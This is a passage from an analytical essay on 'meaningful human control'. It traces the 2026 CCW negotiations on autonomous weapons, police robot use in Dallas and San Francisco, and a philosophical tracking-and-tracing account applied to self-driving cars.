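Pakistan's more important argument was that judgement determines what the law requires in a particular attack, and control makes that judgement effective. The chair's draft said that people exercise control, directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the expected effects that the use will be lawful. Pakistan's delegate warned that a state could then substitute a good-faith prediction for control and satisfy the paragraph regardless of its ability to restrain the weapon afterwards.

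Earlier that day the United States had suggested that people should give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. Pakistan welcomed this, but asked what "giving effect" meant. If it means only that personnel act with care, a careful commander meets the requirement even if the weapon cannot be restrained at all. "Care is a standard of conduct", the delegate said, whereas capacity is an ability to act. The commander who launched the radar hunter, for example, took care but lacked that capacity. The same distinction separates the Pentagon's directive from the 2013 phrase.

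Ireland proposed closing this gap by requiring that people "retain the capacity" to give effect to their judgement throughout the system's operation. Singapore replied that this contradicts the idea of autonomy. Air defences may face missiles that arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return, after which no person can call off the attack, although an autonomous weapon's software might still do so.

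Finland is right that "throughout" is too strict if it means until the moment of impact, since no one can recall a fired artillery shell either. Norway had a better reading. Whenever the law requires a judgement, someone must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that time. Norway's delegate pointed to the duty of constant care in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires reassessment as circumstances change. On this reading, a ship's gun that fires for ten seconds at an incoming missile may need no human intervention, because nothing relevant is likely to change in that time, but a munition that circles a city for six hours very probably does need it.

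The United States accepted a weaker version. It proposed listing measures to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement", but only "to the extent feasible". Feasibility is an established idea in the law of war, but it also depends on what engineers have built. The radar hunter cannot feasibly be recalled because its designers left out the radio link, so the American wording could excuse its commander from a duty that Norway would enforce. The United States could answer that an enemy can jam a radio link or use it to locate the munition. That will sometimes be a good reason to leave the link out, but its absence is then a reason to keep the flight short.

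The Red Cross took a position between the two camps. Its delegate agreed that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but said it does require people to control the weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, by anticipating, directing and limiting them. This is close to Article 36's original wording, "over individual attacks", and it addresses the worry that control would mean constant supervision. What this requires in practice depends on how far ahead a user can honestly claim to foresee the weapon's effects.

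### Does existing law already do the work?

These arguments stemmed from a disagreement about whether the wording on control and judgement should add anything to the law. Israel maintained that humanitarian law is sufficient for any weapon with autonomous functions. It wanted the paragraph to specify the legal result and leave the decision-making process open, and it denied that the law requires a human determination for each use. Australia called control and human judgement a means of complying with the law rather than a separate obligation. On this view, a state that uses an autonomous weapon lawfully has met its obligations, and a new standard of control would either add nothing or forbid lawful attacks.

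Most supporters of the stronger wording did not claim to be creating a new duty. The Red Cross said that control over effects follows from existing rules. But supporters wanted to avoid "merely restating IHL" (international humanitarian law), as Belgium put it. The existing rules require a commander to take feasible precautions but don't specify how long a machine may search, or how many targets it may attack, before someone must look again. Commanders used to settle these questions without thinking about them, because a person had to be present for each attack. When no one has to be present, a general rule may well be too vague to distinguish a careful commander from a careless one.

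States also disagreed over the practical measures listed after the disputed phrase. These included a responsible chain of command, limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of an operation, a bar on substantial changes to the mission without human approval, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. The Red Cross regarded them as a minimum for every autonomous weapon, though the details would vary. Australia could not accept wording that required them in all circumstances, and Israel wanted the text to call them measures that states "can include, where appropriate". Norway's delegate called In den Bosch's draft "quite clever" for making the list neither mandatory nor optional.

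Belgium pointed out that a requirement of human approval could be met by someone outside the operation, such as an employee of the manufacturer who agreed to a new mission proposed by the weapon. It therefore asked for approval by a person operating the system. Nigeria and Norway wanted to restore a limit on the number of engagements allowed before a person must authorise more. This would have addressed Article 36's earlier concern that one "attack" could grow to cover a whole campaign.

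The United States took a firmer position on the list than its reputation suggests. It said that three measures are always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. It also objected that requiring only that users "can" limit a weapon's effects was too weak, since the law requires them to do so. China wanted human control at the core of the paragraph, but asked the Group to remove the limits on scale, duration and area and keep only the limits on types of target. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia told a later meeting that human control is important but that each state should choose its forms and methods.

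A government's preference for the word "control" is a poor guide to how much control it would accept. The limits on time, area and targets are more informative, because an inspector or a court could check whether a commander set them.

### The report of 4 September 2026

On 3 September In den Bosch circulated a revised draft without a paragraph against states making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that could not comply with humanitarian law. According to a United Nations transcript, he removed it because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum and Austria regretted the deletion, but both were willing to work with the draft. By the end, the Group had also dropped clauses on predictability and explainability.

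Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or a stronger one, and named the paragraph on human control and judgement as an element to keep. On the evening of Friday, 4 September, the chair proposed that delegates "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and finish in another room. The report is therefore dated 4 September, although the talks ended in the early hours of 5 September.

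The adopted report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, uses the inverted order, with control before human judgement. The following week, In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting that the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", describes how people exercise them and contains a set of relevant measures. The reference to armed conflict follows an American suggestion. Several states had wanted a broader reference to international law, with humanitarian law as its most important part. After two years of joining judgement and control, the group separated them within a week and returned to a formula close to the July 2024 draft, in which "control" also had no adjective and "human" applied only to judgement.

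The report defines the weapons broadly. Aurel Sari's EJIL: Talk! article *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes paragraph 25, which covers a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without an operator's intervention. Sari warns that a sensor might count as part of a weapon merely because it could feed data to one. Before adoption, the chair put on record that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designer intended. He also confirmed that a weapon can meet the definition even if people chose its class of targets, so Harpy is still covered.

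Türkiye sought to minimise the legal weight of the wording on control. According to another United Nations transcript, its delegate told the meeting that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct control at every phase of use. Türkiye reads "must" in the text as describing duties that a state already has. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, the source of the Article 57 duties on which Norway relied. The delegate added that the Group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

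Türkiye joined the consensus only on this understanding. Its statement does not fix the text's meaning for other governments, but it makes the report hard to cite as proof that all parties had accepted a new duty of control. France, which supported the text, had also pointed out that it was not a treaty.

In den Bosch called the outcome "a monumental result". Austria said it remained well below expectations, and its delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) described the report as "significantly watered down". These judgements are compatible, since the Group had never before agreed on such a detailed set of elements and managed to do so partly because the reluctant states had removed what they disliked.

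### A mandate without a legal form

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with a proposal, backed by a clear majority, to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) followed the wording through the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark text that delegations have not agreed on. On Friday, the term "framework protocol" appeared on the screen, but few people seemed to know what it meant.

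The majority kept making concessions after midnight. At about two in the morning on Saturday, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, delegates had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removed "prohibitions and restrictions".

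The new mandate gives the Group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. This goes further than the previous mandate, which covered only the *elements* of an instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Any party can still refuse a binding form then, so the two years could produce another text with the same status as the September report.

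Jurist reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that humanitarian law already governs the technology. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Midway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward" and noted that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible.

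The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for binding rules. It described the purpose of those rules in language used in 2013, as it had during the conference, when it urged states to act now "to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force". Some delegations also still use the phrase. A United Nations transcript records Mexico using it on 2 September while discussing how well users must understand a weapon.

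No CCW consensus text has required "meaningful human control". The parties agreed on "human responsibility" in 2019 and on "control and human judgement" in September 2026, and in November they agreed to keep drafting. The phrase has shaped what many governments ask for, but its supporters have never found a version that all 128 parties would accept.

### Votes in the General Assembly

Supporters have done much better where a majority can decide. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports a similar level of support in October 2026. These totals show broad support for action, but the resolutions aren't binding, so voting for one is a much smaller commitment than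 joining a treaty. The campaign counted only 98 states as open to a binding instrument.

The General Assembly votes separately on military AI in general. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States supported one such resolution in 2024 but joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in opposing a similar one the next year. The American delegation feared that the resolution could lead to global governance of the technology, an objection that was much broader than the wording on control.

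Løvold concludes that states which want legal rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. Governments negotiated the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions this way, without waiting for every military power. A new treaty could explicitly require meaningful human control. But the United States and Russia have joined neither of the earlier treaties, and they could also stay out of a new one and keep their own standards of judgement.

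## Police robots and lethal force outside war

The Geneva talks are about war, but police officers also kill people, under stricter law, and many departments already own robots. In public debate, "killer robot" can mean a robot that delivers lethal force, one that a person operates from a distance, or one that chooses its own target. The machines at issue in Dallas in 2016 and San Francisco in 2022 could kill by remote control but did not choose their targets.

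### Dallas, July 2016

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, shot and killed five police officers in Dallas as a rally against police shootings was ending. He then took cover in a college building, where hours of negotiation failed. Officers put an explosive on the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, steered the robot towards him and detonated the explosive, killing him. The charge was a pound of C4, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *No charges for Dallas officers who killed sniper during rally* (2018), and no American police department had used a robot this way before.

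The police chief, David Brown, said that officers had "improvised this whole idea in about 15, 20 minutes". In DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016), Brown said he asked how much explosive they were using and told them not to bring the building down, "but that was the extent of my guidance". The department had bought the robot in 2008 to inspect suspected bombs. Fortune (2016) pointed out that robots of this type are not autonomous, because a person has to direct their movements.

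The killing meets most of what Article 36 asked for in 2013. Officers assessed a single attack on one identified man and started it by a positive action. The robot gave them distance but made none of their decisions. A grand jury later reviewed their actions and declined to bring charges. The officers may not have known enough about the target area, however. Two students were hiding in the building, and police led them out only the next morning. If the officers didn't know about the students, they lacked information an attacker should have, but they would have lacked it just as much if they had thrown a grenade down the corridor.

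Outsiders can't check much of this. CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* reports that the Associated Press asked for the ballistic reports and negotiation transcripts but did not get them. Brown wrote about the decision in his autobiography, but deliberately did not read the investigative file before writing it.

### San Francisco's two votes

A 2021 California law, Assembly Bill 481, requires police departments to get their local government's approval for certain equipment, including "unmanned, remotely piloted" vehicles. San Francisco's police had 17 ground robots, five of them broken, and their first draft policy did not address the use of force by robots. According to Michigan Public (2022), Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, added the sentence "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person," but the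 police crossed it out and replaced it with wording of their own. The Rutherford Institute's *San Francisco Police Department's Proposed Use of Equipment Policy* (2022), a letter of protest from a civil-liberties group, quotes the new wording, which allowed police to use robots for deadly force when the risk of death to the public or to officers was imminent and "outweighs any other force option".

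The San Francisco Board of Supervisors tightened this policy and passed it by 8 votes to 3 on 29 November 2022. The text, preserved in the board's *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022), required an imminent risk of death to members of the public. Officers also had to have tried other kinds of force or de-escalation, or to have evaluated them and concluded that they would not work. Only the chief or one of two other senior commanders could authorise the robot's use. After the vote, the police department said in *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) that trained officers operated every robot remotely. It said it had no plans to fit robots with firearms, but that in extreme cases a robot might carry an explosive charge to breach a building or incapacitate someone inside.

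On 5 December the three supervisors who had voted no joined dozens of protesters outside City Hall. One slogan, reported in Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022), was "We all saw that movie… No Killer Robots." Gordon Mar, who had voted for the policy, switched sides. He said he was "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent it would set for other cities, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022).

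On 6 December the Board voted 8–3 to replace the permission with the sentence "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option", and then passed the amended policy 11–0. The final vote, on 13 December, was 10–1. The supervisors also sent the question of lethal robots back to a committee, so they could still revisit it.

The sentence they adopted bans only *deadly* force, so it is narrower than the one Peskin first proposed. Police in Oakland had wanted to arm robots with shotguns but settled for pepper spray after public opposition. Peskin's original sentence would have barred San Francisco's police from arming robots even with pepper spray. The adopted version does not prohibit this, although state law would still require the department to get the Board's approval for the new use.

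### What more control would not have fixed

Under the policy of 29 November, a senior commander would have authorised each lethal use, and an officer would have steered the robot and set off the charge. An officer needs no such permission to fire a pistol. The robot policy was therefore stricter than the ordinary rules for police shootings, at least in how much human decision it required.

The objectors mostly had other concerns. Dean Preston, one of the three supervisors who had opposed the policy from the start, wanted the city to reduce police force rather than give officers "new tools to kill people". The Rutherford Institute worried about excessive force by militarised police. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, warned of "mission creep", in which police buy equipment for extreme cases and gradually use it in everyday ones. EFF read the policy as allowing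 robots at "all arrests and all searches with warrants" and only then restricting when they could kill. After the reversal, its analyst Matthew Guariglia, quoted by The Robot Report, thanked local residents and the three supervisors who had led the opposition for the vote against "deadly force with remote-controlled robots", so EFF evidently knew that people would be operating the machines.

The policy would not have let a robot select a target, although some of the public alarm was about automation, as the slogan about the movie suggests. People who think the police kill too readily will not feel safer just because an officer presses the button. They need a rule on when officers may kill or what equipment police may own, which "meaningful human control" does not provide.

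### When police may kill

The *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), which a UN crime-prevention congress adopted, set out the usual standard for police use of force. Officers must try non-violent means first, as far as possible. They may use firearms only against grave dangers, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when less extreme means are insufficient. Intentional killing is permissible only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Officers should identify themselves and give a warning unless that would be dangerous or pointless, and they must get medical help to anyone they injure.

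The law of war is much more permissive than the law on policing. A soldier may shoot an enemy combatant, even one who is asleep and poses no immediate threat. Under the rule of proportionality, the only harm a soldier must weigh is the expected harm to civilians, whereas a police officer must also weigh the suspect's life.

Dallas is a harder case under this standard than under the 2013 one. Johnson had killed five people and was still exchanging fire with officers. Live Science's *'Bomb Robot' Kills Dallas Shooter* quotes Brown as saying, "We saw no other option but to use our bomb robot". In *Robot Bomb Used to Kill Dallas Suspect Appears to Be First Time* (Jacobo, 2016), the criminologist David Klinger says the decision made "perfect sense". Investigators later collected 118 shell casings from the 44-foot hallway between Johnson and the negotiators, so anyone in that hallway was in danger.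 Whether the killing was strictly unavoidable depends on whether the police could have pulled back, kept Johnson contained and waited, which the published record is too thin to settle.

San Francisco's first policy came close to the UN standard, but it let a commander approve the robot's use after evaluating the alternatives without trying them. That may be reasonable when a gunman is killing hostages and there is no time to try anything else. In a slower standoff, the policy would let officers skip negotiation that might have ended it.

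### Heyns's argument against autonomous force

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. His 2014 report to the UN General Assembly questioned whether even remotely controlled weapons should be as readily lawful in policing as in war. The state owes protection to the people it polices and has no such relationship with an enemy, so police officers have a much stronger duty than soldiers to consider the individual case before using force, including what the person intends. Unmanned systems also generally can't capture anyone.

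Heyns thought autonomous weapons were worse because they might be unable to read human intentions well enough to decide how much force a situation permits, and because being subjected to force by a machine could be an affront to human dignity. By 2016 Heyns had concluded that weapons without meaningful human control should have no role in law enforcement. But Heyns accepted that a machine can extend people's abilities when they keep control of it, and thought they should then be held to a higher standard because they have more command over the force they use.

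The premise about machines' abilities is the least secure. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) defends it by citing the difficulty of interpreting tone of voice and facial expressions. It adds that a frightened person may behave differently in front of a robot, which could mistake that behavior for a threat. But the report qualifies its claim with "at least at this point", and it acknowledges that police officers also violate these rights, sometimes egregiously. AI has improved quickly, and the case for a ban based on its current limits will weaken as it improves further. Good performance in war wouldn't settle the matter either. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016) argues that autonomous weapons could potentially comply with the rules on hostilities, but that people should still keep making some decisions.

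Dignity is also a difficult premise because it covers too much. Heyns's example was the use of unmanned systems against striking miners, which people could see as "less than human treatment" even if the weapons were not lethal. That objection applies equally to robots with and without an operator. Human Rights Watch has a narrower version, that an autonomous weapon reduces its target to data points. This applies specifically to machines that select people, though it is not obvious that someone targeted this way would be worse off than someone shot by a panicking officer.

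The duty to judge each case seems to be the strongest part of the argument, because it applies however capable the machine is. In war, a commander can approve a class of targets in advance, such as the enemy radars that Harpy attacks. In policing, no description of a person, such as "armed man" or "escaped prisoner", makes it lawful to kill everyone who fits it. An officer who activates an autonomous weapon cannot know whether killing will be strictly unavoidable an hour later, so the officer would have to leave that judgement to the machine.

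A defender of such weapons could reply that only the result matters in law, so a machine that fired only when killing really was unavoidable would break no rule. The Basic Principles suggest otherwise, since they address "law enforcement officials" and require them to give warnings, help the injured and file reports. But the drafters in 1990 are unlikely to have had robots in mind. Heyns's conclusion therefore follows if the law requires a *person* to make the judgement, but is much less certain if the law requires only that the judgement be correct.

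*Human rights implications of autonomous weapon systems in domestic law enforcement* (Spagnolo, 2017) describes the SGR-A1, a sentry gun on South Korea's border that can issue verbal warnings and recognise a person who drops a weapon and raises both hands. Some commentators believe it can decide to fire by itself, but its maker, Samsung, disputes this. If they are right, it follows part of the police procedure by warning people and accepting surrender. But someone who ignores the warning may be deaf, lost or a refugee, and none of these makes them an imminent threat to life.

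### Could remote force mean fewer deaths?

Supporters of San Francisco's policy had an argument that Heyns's premises don't rebut. Officers often shoot because they fear for their own lives. If a robot goes in first, the only people in danger in the room are the suspect and any hostages, so the police can wait, talk and take risks that they would never ask an officer to take.

This is a good argument for using robots but a weaker one for arming them, because a robot with a camera already removes much of the danger. Arming it helps only in the rare case where a suspect must be stopped immediately and officers can't do it themselves. Peskin, who supported the policy at the first vote, called the police's scenario a "virtually unimaginable emergency", according to *San Francisco to Allow Police to Use Robots with Lethal Force*.

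The argument also makes the legal test stricter. If the officers are safe outside, they can't claim self-defence, and only a threat to someone else can justify killing. San Francisco's wording changed in the same way. The police draft counted danger to officers, but the text printed in the ordinance mentions only danger to the public. Heyns wrote more generally in 2014 that technology which helps states to moderate force brings "heightened responsibility".

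EFF predicts the opposite, that police will kill more often once doing so is easy and safe. Very little evidence supports either view. When San Francisco voted, American police departments had rarely used robots to confront or kill anyone.

### The rules in 2025 and 2026

San Francisco's ban was still in the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* in 2026, with the same wording. It appears in the part of the policy about ground vehicles. Drones have their own policy, which the department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists separately. The department says officers deployed ground robots seven times in 2025, always small throwable ones, during high-risk operations and searches. It received no complaints about them and reported no injuries. On 30 June 2026 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors approved continued use of the equipment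 in its *Resolution approving the San Francisco Police Department's Use of Equipment Policy* (2026).

Some manufacturers had also ruled out weapons rather than autonomy. In an open letter of October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers promised not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They did not object to technology that governments already used for defence and law enforcement, so the promise would have done little to prevent the use of a bomb-disposal robot like the one in Dallas.

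In Geneva, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) cited policing as a reason to restrict military weapons. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC warned that autonomous weapons designed to target people could spread to law enforcement, where their use "would likely be incompatible" with human-rights law. It asked states to ban any such weapon that would be triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. The worry is plausible because, as Spagnolo describes, a Pentagon programme already passes surplus military equipment, including robots, to American police.

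Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that requires meaningful human control over all use of force, in policing as well as war. The Group's September 2026 report offers little support for such a broad treaty, because it ties control and human judgement to the law "applicable in armed conflict".

### Did the weapons vocabulary reach the police?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons brought the idea of meaningful human control into the human-rights debate about policing. In May 2014, the day before the first CCW expert meeting, Human Rights Watch's *Keep 'Killer Robots' Out of Policing* (2014) called for a ban on weapons that could fire "without meaningful human intervention", in war or in policing. Amnesty International (2014) asked the same meeting to cover "less-lethal robotic weapons" used outside armed conflict.

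The evidence in Heyns's case improves over time. In May 2013, about six weeks after Article 36 published its paper, Heyns told the UN Human Rights Council that human beings should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war", according to Common Dreams (2013). The wording is similar, but only the date suggests a connection. Heyns then spoke at the 2014 meeting of the CCW, a shared institution. Heyns's report to the General Assembly that year cites *Losing Humanity* when defining autonomous weapons, so that definition has a named source. By 2016 Heyns was using the full phrase "meaningful human control" when discussing the police.

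San Francisco's ordinance, by contrast, does not contain the phrase "meaningful human control". It meets the stricter test for independence because its drafters cited a different source, the California law on police equipment. Its terms, such as "deadly force", "force options" and "de-escalation", come from policing. Protesters did shout about "killer robots", the words in the weapons campaign's name, but they credited a movie on their placards, so the slogan remains in the lowest grade of evidence. The city's dispute ran parallel to the one in Geneva, and its supervisors eventually banned a use of robots that the Geneva phrase would have allowed.

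## The philosophical account that carried the idea to cars and other machines

In February 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed extending "meaningful human control" to self-driving cars in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They took the principle from the weapons debate and credited it to Article 36, and that explicit credit is the best grade of evidence for the borrowing. They also noted that people had so far used the phrase almost only in arguments about banning weapons, so they knew they were extending it.

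The two philosophers thought the weapons debate lacked a theory of meaningful human control. Many governments agreed that humans should keep such control, but nobody could derive laws or design rules from the phrase without a detailed account of what it meant. Existing proposals also conflicted. Roorda held that NATO's targeting procedures could preserve control, whereas other writers insisted that an operator must start each attack shortly before it happens. Van den Hoven, who advised the EU on ethics, favoured "value-sensitive design", in which engineers treat moral values as requirements from the start. The two therefore wanted conditions for control that engineers could design for.

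### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew their theory from the literature on free will, where philosophers have long asked what control people need over their actions to be responsible for them. Some hold that responsibility requires a special human power to escape the causes acting on us, which would mean that people lose responsibility for any decision they hand to a machine. Sceptics think nobody has such a power and nobody is ever responsible. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for actions with ordinary causes, as long as the causes are of the right kind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose a compatibilist theory because a device could be one of those causes.

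The account uses the theory of *guidance control* that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. A person has guidance control over an action if the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A mechanism responds to reasons if a person acting through it would recognise strong reasons to act differently and, in a wide enough range of circumstances, act on them. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a stranger in the street who needs help and know that helping is right, but still be unable to leave the house, so the mechanism behind their behaviour doesn't respond to reasons well enough.

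A mechanism is the person's own if the person has taken responsibility for it, knowing that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly react to them. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons perfectly well, but the reasons are someone else's.

Fischer and Ravizza wrote about individual minds, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued that the mechanism can also include equipment, because people increasingly act through it. If an autopilot is part of how someone gets home, we can ask the same question about the driver and the autopilot together that Fischer and Ravizza asked about one person's mind.

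### Tracking and tracing

The requirement about reasons became the *tracking* condition. A system under meaningful human control must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", and people must be able to verify that it is. This applies no matter how many layers of software and equipment separate a person from the final effects.

The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which the paper illustrates with a tennis match. You watch Federer serve for the Wimbledon title, switch off the television and conclude that he has won. In fact rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing last year's final. Federer does go on to win. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, but you didn't know that he had won, because you would have believed the same if he had lost. A method tracks a fact only if two things hold:

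- if the fact were not so, the method would not indicate that it was;
- if the fact were so, the method would indicate that it was.

A good record doesn't prove that a system tracks the right thing. The paper describes an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs without error. Most of the wolves stood in snow and the huskies didn't. The classifier was responding to the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

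Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track both facts and reasons. A weapon should detect whether there are children at the target, and it should behave differently if the commander's reasons change, for instance because the supposed children turn out to be young men carrying explosives. They don't demand perfect reliability, and they accept that people may have to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose.

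The requirement of ownership became the *tracing* condition. At least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to operate the machine at the moment it acts. Tracking depends on how the system would behave if the facts or reasons were different, and engineers can design that behavior beforehand. Tracing can lead back to an earlier decision. For example, drunk drivers may be too incapacitated to be responsible at the moment of a crash, but they are responsible for choosing to drink when they knew they would drive.

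Aircraft are a more complicated case. In a split-second emergency, pilots normally defer to the collision-avoidance system. Their main duty is to check beforehand, or have someone else check, that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do. If a pilot has done this and the designers misunderstood their own system, responsibility for an accident traces back to the designers.

### A car hits a pedestrian

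Suppose a car steers and brakes by itself, while its driver is supposed to watch the road and be ready to take over. One night a pedestrian crosses the road some distance from a marked crossing. The maker trained the car's software mainly on pictures of people at marked crossings, and the software doesn't recognise this pedestrian, so the car doesn't slow down. The driver, who has had nothing to do for forty minutes, looks up too late. The road authority had approved such cars for this road after reading the maker's test results.

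All three parties had a reason for the car to avoid the pedestrian. The driver wanted to get home without hurting anyone, the maker wanted to sell a safe car, and the road authority sets traffic rules partly to protect people on foot. The car would have braked for the same person at a crossing, so it was tracking the crossing more than the person, much as the classifier tracked the snow. An alert driver or a fence along the road could have made up for this, because people and roads are also part of the system. Neither did, so the system as a whole failed to track a reason that all three parties shared.

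Tracing fails as well, because nobody has both kinds of understanding:

| | Understands what the car can't do? | Accepts responsibility for what it does? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | No: trusts the car to detect everyone and overestimates how quickly a person can take over | Yes: agreed to this in the terms of use |
| Maker | Yes: its engineers know about the gap in the training pictures | No: assumes that the terms of use make the driver responsible |
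| Road authority | No: relied on the maker's tests | No: thinks that its approval covers only the road |

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, give the split between driver and maker as an example of how tracing can fail. It can fail even if the driver sincerely accepts responsibility and the maker knows the system's limits.

Tracking can also fail when tracing succeeds. Suppose the maker's chief engineer knows how often the software fails to detect people away from crossings and fully accepts responsibility for the result. The engineer can fairly be held responsible when the car hits the pedestrian, but the car is no better at avoiding people.

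Tracing can fail alone only if the software works well. Suppose it recognises people reliably wherever they are, and the pedestrian steps out from behind a lorry three metres ahead. The car brakes at once, as everyone would want, but can't stop in time and kills the pedestrian. The maker bought the software from a company that has since closed, nobody left understands what the software can do, and each party assumes another is responsible. The car responded to the right reasons, but no one can properly answer for it or foresee its next failure. If someone could, both conditions would hold but the pedestrian would still have died, so meaningful control in this sense doesn't rule out accidents.

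The two failures call for different remedies. Better software would improve tracking, and so would separate lanes that keep the cars away from pedestrians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest such lanes as a way to keep a car with limited abilities under control. To improve tracing, they recommend new training and licences for drivers, along with psychological research into whether drivers can do what the makers expect of them.

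### What changes when the machine is a weapon

Harpy's long flight failed Article 36's 2013 test because the enemy moved the radar next to a hospital and nobody had judged a strike on it there. The weapon fails the tracking condition because it would dive on the radar with or without a hospital nearby. It may still meet the tracing condition if the commander knows this and accepts responsibility for it.

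If engineers added software that reliably detected hospitals and called off the attack, the weapon might track the commander's reasons even though nobody had judged a strike on any particular radar. It could then satisfy both of the 2018 conditions and still fail the 2013 test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply control to the whole system, including the commander, the weapon, its designers and the military's procedures, rather than to each individual attack.

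They were still strict about existing weapons, and agreed with critics that the robots of 2018 could not tell civilians from fighters well enough to start attacks without supervision. They also agreed with Roorda that a controller need not be close to the effects in time or space, but doubted that NATO's procedures were sufficient. A general would have to assess the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, the risk of enemy tampering and the training of its operators, among other things. Requiring generals to assess all this doesn't make them capable of it, and people who rely on computers may also feel less responsible for the results. Future weapons might still meet their standard if the technology and the institutions around it improved.

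Under the 2018 account, a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the law of war, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, still has meaningful control over it. The weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though they are bad, and the commander is plainly to blame. A weapon may not be under meaningful control even when everyone means well, if its programmers know its limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. The account makes responsibility the main purpose of control, whereas accountability was only one of Article 36's requirements.

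### Near and distant reasons

People usually have several reasons for an action. A driver steers right to leave the motorway, leaves the motorway to get home, and wants to get home to be rested for work. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange these reasons on a "proximity scale", according to how closely they influence what the system does. They build on the work of the traffic psychologist John Michon, who divided driving into operational control such as steering, tactical manoeuvres such as overtaking, and strategic planning of the journey. Beyond these levels they place social norms and values, which come from legislators and the public more than from the driver. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a case study of Tesla users, applies the same levels. For example, if a driver wants to change lanes smoothly, the car should do so in a way that the driver considers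 smooth.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio test the scale on a 2016 crash in which a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing its path, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla said he had ignored repeated warnings to take the wheel. The car did respond to the driver's nearest reasons, since it would have slowed down if he had braked. But it failed to respond to his more distant intention of arriving safely. It didn't detect the lorry, and it didn't detect that he was in no position to step in, so it never slowed down and pulled over.

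They conclude that more automation can give people more meaningful control. A car that detects an inattentive driver and stops safely does more of the driving itself, but it serves the driver's intentions better. Participants in the weapons debate had generally seen greater autonomy as a threat to control.

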